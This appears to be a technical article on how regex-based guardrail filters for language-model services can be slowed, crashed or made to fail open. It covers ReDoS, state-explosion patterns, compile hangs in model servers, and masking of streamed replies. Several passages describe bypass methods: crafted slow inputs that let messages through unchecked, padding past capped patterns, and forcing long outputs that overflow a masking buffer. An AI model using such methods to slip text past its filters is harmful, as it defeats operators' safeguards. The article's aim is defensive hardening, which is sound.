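A shorter limit wastes less time but causes more false alarms, as engineers at the software company GitLab found with a filter that limits how many requests a user can send. In the main GitLab application, a slow match could run for 40 seconds before it timed out and the filter let the request through uncounted. In *fix(rate_limit): cap regex match timeout to prevent fail-open*, Van Landuyt and nindurkar cut the limit to 5 milliseconds, about 119 times as long as the slowest genuine match they measured. Despite the title, the filter still allows a request when the shorter limit runs out, as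 one of their tests confirms.

In production, 6,935 harmless web paths then exceeded the limit. None of them needed more than 1.5 milliseconds of matching, but the timeout measured elapsed time, and the program sometimes paused for around 72 milliseconds to free memory. A second change, *fix(rate_limit): raise regex match timeout to 50ms*, by Van Landuyt and nindurkar, raised the limit to 50 milliseconds. On a deliberately overloaded machine, the new limit still interrupted 0.16% of those matches, compared with 1.33% at 5 milliseconds.

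With a timeout, the same text can get different results depending on how busy the machine is. PHP and Perl instead limit the number of steps. A step limit does not vary with load, but the engine can still miss a match, as PCRE did in Cox's benchmark.

A guardrail should treat a timeout as an unfinished check, never as "no match". The safest response to a timeout on a user's message is to reject the message. For a retrieved document, the filter can drop the passage, and for a model's reply, it can withhold the text. This mainly affects whoever sent the slow text, so it is much less disruptive than failing closed when a whole detector is down, which blocks everyone. The time limit has to be short enough that a few slow messages cannot occupy every worker. Because some timeouts are false alarms, a filter could also retry once before rejecting, preferably on a linear-time engine if the pattern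 allows it.

### Length caps and pattern checkers

A limit on text length works well against quadratic patterns. If Stack Overflow had trimmed only lines of up to 1,000 characters, the worst case would have been about 500,000 checks instead of 200 million. Against `(a+)+$`, the limit would have to be around 30 characters, which is too short to be useful for a guardrail.

Patterns whose running time grows with a high power of the input length can also be slow on short texts. FastAPI Guard, a security filter for Python web services, had a pattern whose running time grew with the fifth power. The test in OSV's *GHSA-j47q-rc62-w448* (2025) took 3.8 seconds on 406 characters and 78 seconds on 806. On 1,606 characters, it had not finished after 15 minutes.

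The cap should apply to the whole message, not to parts of the pattern, and the filter should refuse anything longer rather than check only the beginning. OSV's *GHSA-rrf6-pxg8-684g* (2025) shows that after FastAPI Guard's developers limited how many characters each part of a pattern could match, attackers could evade most of the patterns by adding padding.

Pattern checkers look for dangerous regexes before anyone deploys them. The simplest checkers look for warning signs such as one repetition inside another. They are fast but flag harmless patterns and miss harmful ones. More thorough tools analyse the automaton or run the pattern on generated texts. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite scores of 45% and 4% for two research tools, on a measure where 100% means no misses and no false alarms. A clean result is useful evidence that a pattern is safe, but not a guarantee. In the untrusted-pattern setting,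 the service would have to run the checker on every request.

It is also not always obvious how to repair a pattern that a checker has flagged. One common suggestion is to make each `.*` *lazy*, so that it takes as few characters as possible at first. In Graham-Cumming's tests, this reduced the steps for `.*.*=.*` from 555 to 11. With a semicolon added to the end of the pattern, the engine took 5,353 steps to reject the same text, with or without lazy matching.

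Some programming language developers have changed the engine instead. Since version 3.2, released in 2022, Ruby's backtracking engine has recorded the combinations it has tried, but not for patterns with features such as backreferences. C# and the JavaScript platform Node.js offer an automaton engine, but it is off by default. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined nine languages and rated only Rust and Go safe. Six had partial protection, and Python, in which guardrails-detectors, Presidio and FastAPI Guard are written, had none.

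### Are most ReDoS reports noise?

Many developers think the danger is exaggerated. A survey by Bhuiyan and colleagues quotes one critic who calls ReDoS reports "malicious noise", and it lists several official vulnerability records that the software's maintainers dispute. Engineers at GitHub consider the problem "not particularly serious". The survey's findings support much of this criticism. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public account of a real attack that used ReDoS to bring down a service. Only seven of the 35 studies they reviewed considered whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable regex in a complete application.

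Many of the studies also assumed unrealistically long inputs. In one, a ten-second delay required between 100,000 and a million characters, while common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. Automated scanners also ignore how a regex is used, so they will flag a slow pattern that only ever runs on the operator's own configuration file.

The best reply so far is *PUFFERDOS* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that looks for much shorter attack texts and then checks that they work in the complete program. On 17,962 vulnerable regexes, its texts were on average between 97 and 3,872 times shorter than those of an earlier tool, RENGAR, for the same delay. The new tool reproduced 30 of 31 known vulnerabilities, compared with 24 for RENGAR.

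One of its successes was in a syntax-highlighting library with more than 300 million downloads a month. The library shortens its input to 1,000 characters before it runs the regex, and an existing method needed 500,000 characters to cause a ten-second delay. Xu and colleagues found a text that worked despite this limit. In total, they found 59 exploitable flaws in 12 popular projects, and developers had confirmed 21 of them by the time the paper was submitted.

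These results rebut the complaints about length and reachability, at least for those projects. They do not show that attackers use ReDoS in practice, and a developer with limited time can reasonably fix other flaws first. But the objection is weaker for guardrails than for most software. A guardrail runs patterns on text from strangers, so an attacker seldom has trouble reaching the regex. Messages and retrieved documents can also be much longer than a request header. If the guardrail fails open, the attacker gains more than an outage, because the model receives unchecked text.

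## How do counted repetitions and compilation raise the cost?

A linear-time engine prevents the runaway searches that hit Stack Overflow and Cloudflare, but its O(mn) bound is only useful if m is reasonably small. The number of characters in a pattern is a poor guide to m, because a repetition count of 1,000 takes four digits to write but stands for a thousand copies of the repeated expression.

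### Counts multiply

The NFA for `x{1000}` has a thousand character states in a row. Guardrail rules often contain counts because keys and account numbers tend to have fixed lengths. For example, `sk-[A-Za-z0-9]{48}`, a typical pattern for an API key, has m = 51. Each extra digit in a count makes m about ten times larger, and nested counts multiply. In an example from docs.rs, `a{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}` is equivalent to `a{15625}`. The 13-character pattern `a{1000}{1000}` expands to a million states. Limiting each count does not prevent this growth, because an attacker can nest small counts.

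The Rust library keeps counted repetitions in their short form while it parses the pattern and expands them when it builds the NFA. Most patterns compile in a few microseconds to a few milliseconds.

Large character classes also add work. The O(mn) formula treats `\w` as one symbol, but in the Rust library it covers about 140,000 characters from many scripts. The library matches bytes rather than characters, so each copy of `\w` takes many states. In a GitHub bug report, a user measured 41 milliseconds to compile `\w{256}`, whereas Python compiled and matched the same pattern in about 50 microseconds. An operator who compiles each rule once, when the filter starts, will not notice the delay, but a service that compiles a new pattern for every request might. If a rule only needs English letters, digits and underscores, `[0-9A-Za-z_]` avoids most of the extra work.

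### Why the DFA grows exponentially

Counts have a much worse effect on DFAs. The pattern `(a|b)*a(a|b){k}` has the same form as the earlier example `[01]*1[01]{N}`. It matches any text of "a"s and "b"s with an "a" exactly k places before the last character, and its smallest DFA has 2^(k+1) states.

To see why, let k = 2 and take one text that ends in "aba" and another that ends in "abb". If the same two characters are added to each, the final letter of each original text is now two places before the end, so the first text should match and the second should not. A DFA in the same state after both original texts would give them the same result, so it needs a different state for each. The same argument applies to any two different three-letter endings, and there are 2^3 = 8 of them. With k = 30, the DFA needs more than two billion states.

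Searches have this problem because a search in effect puts "anything" in front of every pattern. One rule from Snort, a program that checks network traffic for attacks, is `%[^\x0d\x0a]{1000}`, which matches a percent sign followed by 1,000 characters that are not line breaks. Each percent sign starts a new attempt, and the older attempts continue because those 1,000 characters can include percent signs. The set of active NFA states depends on exactly where the recent percent signs were, so there are about 2^1000 possible sets. A filter that stops at the first match could safely follow only the oldest attempt, because that attempt will finish first and a line break ends them all. But the general construction does not use this shortcut and tracks every attempt.

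Some large counts are harmless to a DFA. In `"[^"]{1000}`, a second quotation mark ends the earlier attempt, so at most one attempt is active at a time. In `[a-z]{1000}`, every letter begins an attempt, so the set of active attempts depends only on the length of the current run of letters. A large count is dangerous when the sender can choose where the rule's opening text recurs inside the counted part.

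A lazy DFA never builds 2^1000 states, but on a text written to exploit the Snort rule, nearly every character leads to a set that is not in the cache. The engine then has to compute the set from up to 1,000 NFA states and store it. If each entry takes four bytes, a full set takes 4 kilobytes and a megabyte of cache holds only about 250 sets, so the engine has to empty the cache every few hundred characters. RE2 can abandon the DFA when direct simulation would be faster (Google, 2018), as can the Rust library. Either way, the time per character rises from one lookup towards m steps, so the search is no longer much faster than the O(mn) bound.

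### How far crafted texts slow linear-time engines

*Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful* (Turoňová, Holík and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022) measured how much an attacker could gain from this. Its tool, GadgetCA, explores a pattern's DFA and generates a text that reaches as many new, large state sets as possible. It ends each line just before the pattern would match, because an engine can stop searching a line once it finds a match.

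The researchers collected 609,992 patterns from software projects, security products and websites. Their main test used the 8,099 patterns whose upper repetition limits added up to more than 20. For each pattern, they ran several engines on about 50 megabytes of crafted text. Four of the engines use lazy DFAs: RE2, the Rust library, the Unix tool `grep`, and SRM, a research engine that Microsoft researchers helped develop.

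| Engine | Average time on random text | Patterns that took over 10 seconds | Patterns that took over 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 0.04 s | 1,181 | 216 |
| RE2 | 0.14 s | 1,116 | 110 |
| Rust | 0.07 s | 295 | 96 |
| SRM | 1.02 s | 391 | 272 |

With the crafted text, RE2 thus took more than ten seconds on 14% of the patterns, and Rust on 4%. With random text, RE2 took that long on only ten patterns and Rust on 70. For 1,066 patterns, the Rust library took at least 100 times as long on the crafted text as on random text, so a benchmark on ordinary messages would have missed the problem. The documentation on docs.rs advises operators who are unsure about a large pattern to benchmark it. It also suggests that a pattern big enough to be slow will probably be slow on any text, but these patterns were exceptions. Turoňová and colleagues suggest running GadgetCA on a rule before deploying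 it.

Large counts caused nearly all of the slow matching. Only 518 of the 435,166 patterns with small counts or none produced more than 1,000 DFA states, compared with 1,600 of the 8,099 patterns with large counts. The researchers attacked those 518 and found about six that took RE2 more than ten seconds and about six that took Rust that long. None took either engine more than 100 seconds. The researchers assumed that the other patterns were safe because their DFAs were small. This assumption is mostly sound, but 24 of the roughly 2,000 patterns they had already slowed down also had small DFAs.

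A guardrail would see much shorter texts than these. One of the slow patterns was "Oid=" followed by 1,000 characters that are not line breaks. RE2 took 228 seconds on 50 megabytes, and Rust took 97. At the same rates, a text of 200,000 characters would take 0.9 seconds with RE2 and 0.4 seconds with Rust, while a typical pattern on random text takes less than a millisecond. These delays are far shorter than the months a backtracking engine can spend on 50 letters, but a steady stream of such messages could still keep several workers busy, and each additional vulnerable rule adds to the time.

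The sender also has to know or guess the rules. Snort's rules are public or available by subscription, and anyone can read the default rules of an open-source guardrail. When the researchers reported their attacks on Snort, its developers replied that they limit the length of the data they match and use timeouts. The researchers pointed out that an attacker can then put the malicious part at the end, where Snort may never check it. Special hardware did not solve the problem either. NVIDIA's BlueField-2 card, which has a built-in regex engine, ran more than 100 times slower on 92 of 617 Snort patterns, and in one case 2,194 times slower.

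Rust's regex library has since had a major rewrite, in 2023, so its timings may have changed. The cause remains, because according to the current documentation the library still writes out every count when it builds the NFA. It is less clear how today's versions of RE2 and `grep` would perform.

### Counting-set automata

The number of DFA states grows so quickly because each combination of running counts needs its own state. *Regex Matching with Counting-Set Automata* (Turoňová, Holík et al., 2020) proposes storing the counts as numbers outside the states. For `.*a.{100}`, the resulting automaton has two states, one for before the first "a" and one for after it. It also keeps a set of numbers that records how many characters have passed since each recent "a".

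Adding 1 to a hundred numbers after every character would still be slow, so the automaton stores when each count began. A clock goes up by one with each character, and a queue holds the clock reading at which each count started. Each count is the current reading minus its starting reading, so moving the clock forward raises all the counts at once. The automaton adds new starting readings to the back of the queue and removes the oldest from the front when its count, which is always the largest, passes the limit. These operations take constant time however large the limit is.

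With `.*a.{3}` and the text "aabab", the automaton works like this:

| Character read | Clock | Starting times in the queue | Counts | Match ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| a | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | no |
| b | 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | no |
| a | 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 0 | yes |
| b | 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | yes |

The program only has to check whether the largest count is 3. If the limit were 1,000, the queue could be longer, but the work per character would be the same.

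The 2020 paper tested a prototype on `(_a){64999}_a`, which existing engines could not search for in a reasonable time. Even with the count lowered to 1,000, they took 6 to 34 seconds on 500 kilobytes of text. The prototype took one second with the full count. It could handle more than 90% of the counting patterns the researchers had collected. The rest need different sets of counts for different parts of the pattern at the same time, but the automaton keeps only one set for each counter.

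The prototype was slower than existing engines on easy texts. In the 2022 tests, it averaged 1.32 seconds on random text, about nine times as long as RE2. It also took more than ten seconds on 121 of the crafted texts. The researchers considered it too immature for production use and suggested that developers build the method into RE2 or a similar engine.

Until they do, an operator can often rewrite the rule. Replacing a count with a star removes the problem but makes the rule match more texts, which causes false alarms. If a blocking rule ends with its count, the operator can instead lower the upper limit to the minimum. For example, `sk-[A-Za-z0-9]{48,200}` and `sk-[A-Za-z0-9]{48}` trigger on exactly the same texts, because every longer match contains a shorter one. This change reduces m from 203 to 51. In a masking rule, however, it would leave the end of a longer key visible.

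### When compiling the pattern hangs the server

Compilation matters most when strangers supply the patterns, as they can with vLLM. A user of this model server can send a regex in the `structured_outputs.regex` field, and the server allows the model to generate only text that matches it. The server has to compile the regex before generation starts. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), published on 6 July, reports that vLLM set no time limit on compilation before version 0.24.0, so one request could hang a worker indefinitely. The record rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10. The flaw affected two of the compilers that vLLM can use, xgrammar and outlines.

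The pattern `(a+)+b` does not cause exponential growth in DFA states, although GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) gives it as a pattern that hangs the worker and blames "exponential DFA state-space explosion" in outlines. It describes the same strings as `a+b`, and a DFA for them needs only three states, plus one for texts that have already failed. Even converting the pattern exactly as written produces at most 32 DFA states, because its NFA has five states, which can form at most 32 different sets. The pattern is a standard test for *backtracking* engines.

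Other patterns can still cause state explosion in outlines. The source code in vLLM's documentation shows that outlines uses Rust's `regex-automata`, and according to docs.rs, building a full DFA with that library takes exponential time in the worst case. vLLM's check rejected lookarounds and backreferences but did not estimate the size of the resulting DFA, so it would have accepted `(a|b)*a(a|b){30}`, whose DFA has two billion states.

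It is harder to say what could have gone wrong in xgrammar. Miggo's *CVE-2025-58446*, the record of an earlier flaw, shows that xgrammar already used an Earley parser in version 0.1.23. Earley parsers combine equivalent partial results, so they should not hang on `(a+)+b`. A compiler that followed every division of the "a"s separately could hang on it, much as a backtracking engine does. In the earlier flaw, a grammar of about 70,000 tokens took minutes to process because one optimisation step was too slow.

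Neither advisory on the 2026 flaw includes a timing or a trace, so it is unclear whether anything hung on `(a+)+b` and, if so, what. The missing time limit was still a fault, and a pattern with a large repetition count is a more plausible way to exploit it.

The first fix was also incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), published on 13 August, calls the second flaw a "missed sibling" of the first. vLLM's developers had not applied their time-limited function, `compile_regex_with_timeout`, to a third compiler, lm-format-enforcer. An attacker without a password could exploit this to occupy a processor core and stall requests for structured output. The record rates the flaw at 5.3, and version 0.26.0 fixed it.

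Nested counts caused a similar hang in llama.cpp, another program for running language models. A description of the fix on SemanticDiff gives the grammar `(([^x]*){0,99}){0,99}`, whose counts multiply to 9,801 copies. The program now calculates how many rules a repetition would create and rejects the grammar if there would be too many. This check takes little computation because it multiplies the counts without writing out the copies.

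### Turning the bound into a time limit

An operator can work out the worst case before any message arrives. Suppose a guardrail runs 50 rules with an average m of 60 on a reply of 200,000 characters. The combined m is 3,000, so the bound is 3,000 × 200,000 = 6 × 10^8 state steps.

In the "Oid=" timings, an average of about 125 attempts were under way at each character, so RE2 performed around 27 million state steps a second and Rust around 65 million, on a processor from 2013. At those rates, 6 × 10^8 steps would take roughly 22 seconds with RE2 and 9 seconds with Rust.

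Real replies should finish far sooner. A text would reach the maximum only if it kept every state of every rule active at every character, which most rules make impossible. A rule for the word "password" can have at most one attempt in progress past its first letter, because the word cannot overlap with itself. The rules that can come close to their limit are those with large counts over broad character classes. Adding one rule with a count of 1,000 would increase this guardrail's budget by a third.

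To guarantee a shorter time, the operator has to limit m, n or both. Limiting the text to 20,000 characters reduces the budget to 6 × 10^7 steps, or about one to two seconds at the same rates. For m, the engines have settings of their own:

- **Rust** has `size_limit`, which makes compilation fail if the NFA takes up too much memory. Materialize's *MAX_REGEX_SIZE_AFTER_COMPILATION*, from a database project that uses the library, gives the default as 10,485,760 bytes. docs.rs warns that this still permits patterns large enough to be slow, so a guardrail may need a lower setting.
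- **RE2** has a memory budget, which according to Google's *RE2, a regular expression library* covers the parser, the compiler and the matching engines. If a pattern is too big, RE2 reports "pattern too large - compile failed", as a copy of its source code published by ROS shows.
- **Go**, whose standard regex library also guarantees linear time, refuses any pattern that creates a count above 1,000, according to a copy of its documentation published by Coinbase. This prevents `a{1000}{1000}`, but the "Oid=" pattern has a count of exactly 1,000 and would be allowed.

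A size limit can also create a gap in the filter. When a rule exceeds the limit, the library returns an error. If the filter logs the error and starts anyway, it runs without that rule. Refusing to start until someone corrects the rule is safer.

The size limit in Rust's regex library failed in versions up to 1.5.4. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-24713* (2022) records that attackers could write patterns that avoided the limit and took an arbitrary amount of time to process. The limit measured memory, and an empty group took none, so the compiler would process the empty group in `(?:){294967295}` nearly 300 million times without reaching the limit. Version 1.5.5 fixed this by counting a small amount of memory for each empty group. The record advises against blocking known bad patterns, because there are practically infinitely many. A time limit on compilation is a useful second safeguard for a service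 that accepts patterns from strangers, since it still works when the estimate of a pattern's size is wrong.

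## Does the bound hold for masking every match and for streamed replies?

The time bounds so far assume that the filter searches each text once. One search is enough for a rule that blocks, but a rule that masks has to find every match, and most engines do this by searching again after each one. When the system streams a reply to the user as the model writes it, the filter also has to decide what to show before it has the whole text.

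### Why repeated searches can take quadratic time

According to the Rust regex crate's documentation, `is_match` reports whether a text contains a match, `find` gives the position of the first match, and `find_iter` goes through all matches. The O(mn) bound covers `is_match` and `find`, but `find_iter` can take O(mn²) time.

The pattern `.*a|b` shows why. It matches either text ending in "a" or a single "b". On the text "bbbb", `is_match` can stop after one letter, but `find` has to read on, because `.*a` comes first in the pattern and would take priority if an "a" appeared later. It reads all four letters, finds no "a", and reports the first "b". An engine that follows the POSIX rule has to read just as far, because a later "a" would give a longer match.

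`find_iter` then starts a new search after the "b" it has just reported, and reads the rest of the text again:

| Search | Letters read | Match reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bbbb | the first "b" |
| 2 | bbb | the second "b" |
| 3 | bb | the third "b" |
| 4 | b | the fourth "b" |

On n letters, this takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 reads. That is 10 reads for four letters and 50,005,000 for 10,000 letters, whereas a single pass over 10,000 letters would take 10,000 reads. Varatalu (2026), in *the quadratic problem nobody fixed*, estimates that a DFA reads about a gigabyte a second. At that speed, 10,000 letters take a twentieth of a second, but 200,000 letters take 20 seconds. The letters must all be on one line, since a dot does not normally match a line break.

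RE2 and Go's regex library have the same weakness as Rust's. According to Varatalu, Cox described the problem in 2009 and found the same loop in the original version of the Unix tool `awk`.

The Rust documentation warns about this for cases where strangers supply both the pattern and the text, but an operator can also write a vulnerable rule by accident. Suppose a rule should mask a private key from its header to its footer, or only the header if there is no footer:

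```
BEGIN KEY(.*?END KEY)?
```

Suppose also that the operator has turned on the option that lets a dot match line breaks. An attacker can then send "BEGIN KEY " 20,000 times, or 200,000 characters. After each header, the engine searches to the end of the text for a footer, so it reads about two billion characters in total.

Changing the rule to `BEGIN KEY.*?(END KEY|$)` fixes it. The new rule masks everything up to the footer or, if there is none, up to the end of the text. On the attacker's text, the first match covers everything, so the engine has nothing left to search. The new rule also hides a key whose footer is missing, which the old one left visible. However, if a message merely mentions the header, the rule masks everything after it.

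Most guardrail rules do not have this problem. A social security number always has 11 characters, so the engine does not need to read past the match. Varatalu gives the example of `[A-Z][a-z]+`, where the first character that is not a lower-case letter ends the match. For a plain list of forbidden words, the Aho–Corasick algorithm of 1975 finds every occurrence, including overlapping ones, in one pass.

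### Stopping at the earliest end

An engine can restore the O(mn) bound by ending each match at the first position where the text satisfies the pattern. With `.*a|b`, it then reports each "b" as soon as it reads it. Rust's `regex-automata` library has a setting for this called `earliest`. Varatalu describes Hyperscan, another automaton-based regex library, as working on the same principle.

However, the earliest-match rule finds different matches. In Varatalu's example, `a+` on the text "aaaa" normally gives one match of four letters, but under this rule it gives four matches of one letter each.

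Ending a match as early as possible can leave sensitive text visible in a masking filter. For example, if the rule for account numbers is `\d{8,12}`, Rust's `earliest` setting ends the match in 123456789012 after eight digits. The remaining four digits are too few for another match, so the user sees "9012". Hyperscan reports every position where a match ends, here after each digit from the eighth to the twelfth. A filter would have to combine these reports itself to mask the whole number. Rules with a fixed length, such as the social security rule, give the same result either way.

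### Reading the text in both directions

In the work on POSIX matching, Uezato also proves that finding all the non-overlapping matches and their capture groups takes O(mn) time in total for any non-empty text. The quadratic cost of finding every match is therefore avoidable, at least for longest matches, contrary to the Rust documentation's claim that "There is no way to avoid this."

The algorithm's backward scan records, for each position, where the longest match starting there would end. For `.*a|b` on the text "babb", the scan gives:

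| Position, in the order of the scan | Letter | Longest match starting there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | b | b |
| 3 | b | b |
| 2 | a | a |
| 1 | b | ba |

The program then goes through the matches from left to right. It looks up position 1, reports "ba", and jumps to position 3. It reports "b" there, moves to position 4, and reports the last "b". The backward scan has already determined where each match ends, so the program never searches for an "a" again. To find the capture groups, it processes each match once more. The matches do not overlap, so their combined length is at most n.

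Rust chooses between alternatives by Perl's rule, not by the longest match, so Uezato's theorem does not directly cover it. But a similar approach should work. Uezato cites a 2004 algorithm by Frisch and Cardelli that reads the text backwards to record which choices can still succeed, then reads it forwards and always takes the preferred one. This algorithm also takes O(mn) time.

Finding all longest matches in linear time is not new either. In *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time*, Dalirrooyfard and Ye (2026) study how software splits text into pieces for language models. One step is to take the longest match repeatedly, and they credit a linear-time algorithm for this to a 1998 paper by Reps. General-purpose regex engines have lacked such a method.

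### RE# and its hardened mode

RE#, an engine by researchers at Tallinn University of Technology and Microsoft, finds longest matches and has extra operators for combining and negating patterns. Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits (2024) proved that it finds a single match in time linear in the length of the text, but acknowledged that finding all matches could still take quadratic time for some patterns and texts. In March 2026, Varatalu described a *hardened mode* for RE# that removes this quadratic worst case.

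In both modes, RE# makes two passes:

1. A DFA reads the text from right to left and marks every position where a match could start.
2. A second DFA reads from left to right and finds the longest match at the marked positions.

In the normal mode, the second pass handles one match at a time. If it must read far ahead to find where a match ends, it may read the same text again for the next match. The hardened mode keeps a set of candidate matches and advances all of them with each character. It adds a candidate only at a marked position, so it spends no time on attempts that cannot succeed. Candidates in the same state can share a step, for the same reason that Thompson's program keeps one entry for all attempts in the same state. Varatalu gives the running time as O(n × S) but does not define S, which is presumably the number of states.

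On a pattern and text that cause quadratic time in the normal mode, Varatalu measured these times:

| Input size | Normal mode | Hardened mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 ms | 0.028 ms |
| 5,000 | 18 ms | 0.146 ms |
| 10,000 | 73 ms | 0.303 ms |
| 50,000 | 1,800 ms | 1.6 ms |

Going from 10,000 to 50,000 makes the normal mode take about 25 times as long, as expected for quadratic growth, and the hardened mode about five times as long, as expected for linear growth.

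On ordinary text, the hardened mode is slower. Searching for `[A-Z][a-z]+` took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 2.2, and searching for `\w{3,8}` took 22 instead of 2.6. Varatalu puts the general slowdown at 3 to 20 times and leaves the mode off by default, because most patterns do not need it.

A guardrail can usually afford the slowdown. Even at a twentieth of a gigabyte a second, a reply of 200,000 characters takes only four milliseconds. Missing features are a bigger obstacle:

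- **Capture groups.** RE# reports only where each whole match begins and ends. To mask only part of a match, a filter would have to run a second engine on it.
- **Lazy repetition.** RE# does not support `.*?`, so the operator would have to rewrite the private key rule.
- **Lookarounds.** The normal mode supports them, but the hardened mode rejects any pattern that contains one.
- **Streaming.** The program has to pass in the whole text at once.

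The Rust version of RE# had also not reached its first stable release in March 2026. The evidence for its hardened mode is the developer's own description and benchmarks. Varatalu mentioned a forthcoming paper at PLDI, a programming languages conference. *EREQ* (Zhuchko, Varatalu and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote for PLDI 2026, is about adding quantifiers to regular expressions, judging by its title, and not about finding all matches. Uezato's proof supports the general claim that linear time is possible, but it concerns a different algorithm.

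### A number split between two chunks

A backward scan cannot start until the text is complete, so these methods do not suit a reply that the model is still writing. A streamed reply arrives in chunks, often only a few characters long, and a social security number usually spans several of them.

Suppose one chunk ends with "My SSN is 123-4" and the next is "5-6789". A filter that searches each chunk separately finds nothing, because neither chunk contains the whole number. A filter that simulates an automaton can instead keep its active set when a chunk ends and continue from there. For the rule `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`, number the states so that state 1 is the start, state 6 means that five characters have matched, and state 12 is the accepting state:

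| Character read | Active set afterwards |
|---|---|
| (end of the first chunk) | 1, 2, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| - | 1, 8 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 9 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 10 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 11 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 12 |

At the end of the first chunk, state 6 represents the attempt that has matched "123-4". The second chunk takes this attempt to state 12, as it would if the text had arrived in one piece. The filter reads each character once, so the total time is still O(mn), and between chunks it has to store at most m + 1 states.

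Many regex libraries do not let a program save the active set. The program can instead keep the last few characters of the text and search them again with the next chunk. Ten characters are enough for the social security rule, because a match that ends in the new chunk can include at most ten characters from before that chunk. No fixed number is enough for a rule whose matches have no maximum length.

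The filter could also search the whole reply received so far whenever a chunk arrives. This finds every match, but the running time becomes quadratic again. If a reply of 20,000 characters arrives four characters at a time, the filter reads about 50 million characters instead of 20,000.

If a rule ends in the word boundary `\b` and a chunk ends in "123-45-6789", whether the rule matches depends on the next chunk, which might begin with another digit. A filter that treats the end of the chunk as the end of the text will report a match too early.

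### How much text to hold back

A filter that carries the active set across chunks detects the number, but only after its last digit arrives. If the filter has already sent the first chunk, the user has seen "123-4". To mask the number completely, the filter has to hold back any text that could still be part of a match.

The filter can tell from the active set how much text to hold back. At the end of the first chunk, the oldest attempt in progress began at the "1", so the filter can show "My SSN is " and must hold back "123-4". If the next character is a letter, every attempt fails and the filter can release the held text immediately. Text without digits passes through with no delay.

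Dalirrooyfard and Ye call the output that is safe to release the *stable prefix*. For a masking filter, this is the longest piece of output that will be correct whatever text comes next. The filter risks showing part of a match if it releases more than this, and delays the reply unnecessarily if it releases less.

Bifrost's *Custom Regex*, the manual for a guardrail that runs on Go's linear-time engine, includes five ready-made rules. All five end in `\b`, so the filter may have to hold a complete match until the next character arrives.

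| Rule | Most characters held back |
|---|---|
| US social security number | 11 |
| IPv4 address | 15 |
| US phone number | 17 |
| Credit card-like number | 38 |
| Email address | no limit |

These limits follow from the patterns. The card rule, for example, allows up to 19 digits with a space or hyphen after each.

The email rule begins with `[A-Z0-9._%+-]+@` and ignores case, so almost any word could start an address. The filter has to hold each word until it reaches a space or another character that cannot appear before the "@". This delays ordinary prose by a few letters, but the delay has no limit when a long run of letters and digits contains no space.

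### Which patterns force an unlimited delay

Not every pattern without a maximum length has this effect. Li, Yang and Mamouras (2026), in *Static Analysis for Efficient Streaming Tokenization*, show how to tell which ones do. They study tokenizers, which split a text by always taking the longest match from the current position. Masking becomes the same task if we add a rule that matches any single character, to cover the text between matches.

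Their measure, the *token neighbor distance*, is the largest gap in length between one possible match and the next longer one. With the rule for single characters added, it gives these results:

- For the social security rule, without `\b`, the distance is 10. A single "1" counts as ordinary text, and the next longer match that could start with it has 11 characters.
- For `\d+`, the distance is 1. A match can have any length, but every further digit gives a longer match, so one more character always shows whether the match has ended.
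- For `\d*0`, which matches a run of digits ending in zero, the distance is infinite. After "10", any number of other digits could come before the next zero.

If the distance is infinite, the filter may have to wait until the reply ends. Li and colleagues prove this with three rules: `a`, `b` and `(a|b)*c`. While a stream contains only "a"s and "b"s, the tokenizer cannot output anything. The whole stream is one match if a "c" arrives at the end; otherwise, each letter is a separate match. The tokenizer has to store everything it has read, and no algorithm can avoid this because the correct output depends on text that has not arrived.

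A small distance also rules out the quadratic running time described earlier. Li and colleagues show that if the distance is k, even the simple method of restarting after each match takes only O(kn) time for a fixed set of rules. Their analysis calculates k before the program reads any text, so an operator could use it to check masking rules in advance, although the calculation can be very slow for some patterns.

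When the distance is large or infinite, the method of Dalirrooyfard and Ye still keeps the total time linear for a fixed pattern, but the user still has to wait. Their program stores text in a queue as it arrives. When a match ends, the program uses information kept in the queue to calculate which state the automaton would have reached by rereading the text after the match, so it doesn't have to reread that text.

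The earliest-match rule does not solve the problem for masking either. Varatalu points out that with this rule any pattern works on a stream, because the engine can report a match as soon as it is complete. Such a report is enough to raise an alarm or stop the reply. But an email address is complete only some time after the "@", and by then the user has seen the name before the "@" unless the filter held that text back.

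Operators can limit the delay by writing the rule so that matches never cross a line break, which lets the filter process one complete line at a time. An earlier version of Varatalu's post, *yes, all longest regex matches in linear time is possible*, suggests this for RE#, since the engine can then run both passes on each line. Operators can also replace an open-ended repetition with a bounded one, such as at most 64 characters before the "@", but this increases m, and the rule may miss all or part of a longer address.

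For the private key, the change that removed the quadratic running time also removes most of the delay. Under the original rule, the filter has to hold everything after a header until a footer arrives or the reply ends. Under `BEGIN KEY.*?(END KEY|$)`, it hides that text whether or not a footer follows, so it can show a label as soon as the header is complete and discard what follows until the footer arrives.

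A filter may also limit how much text it holds, to save memory or avoid delaying the reply. If it releases the text when it reaches that limit, anyone who can influence the reply can defeat the rule by making the model write a long enough run of characters. Masking the held text or stopping the reply is safer.

### Streaming when a rule blocks

Blocking is the easiest action to compute, but it can cause the longest delay. If a match should prevent the user from seeing any of the reply, the filter has to hold the entire reply, because the match might be in the last line. If the filter only has to stop the reply before the forbidden text, it can hold back the same amount of text as it would for masking. A rule that only records matches needs no delay.

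Bifrost offers all three actions, and its documentation says that how a streamed reply is delivered depends on whether the matching patterns detect, redact or can block.

Operators can test a product by having the model repeat an invented social security number and recording the chunks that the user's software receives. Checking only the finished message on the screen is not enough, because a program may display the number briefly and then replace it.

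## Which guardrail products have the bound, and which regular rules do they refuse?

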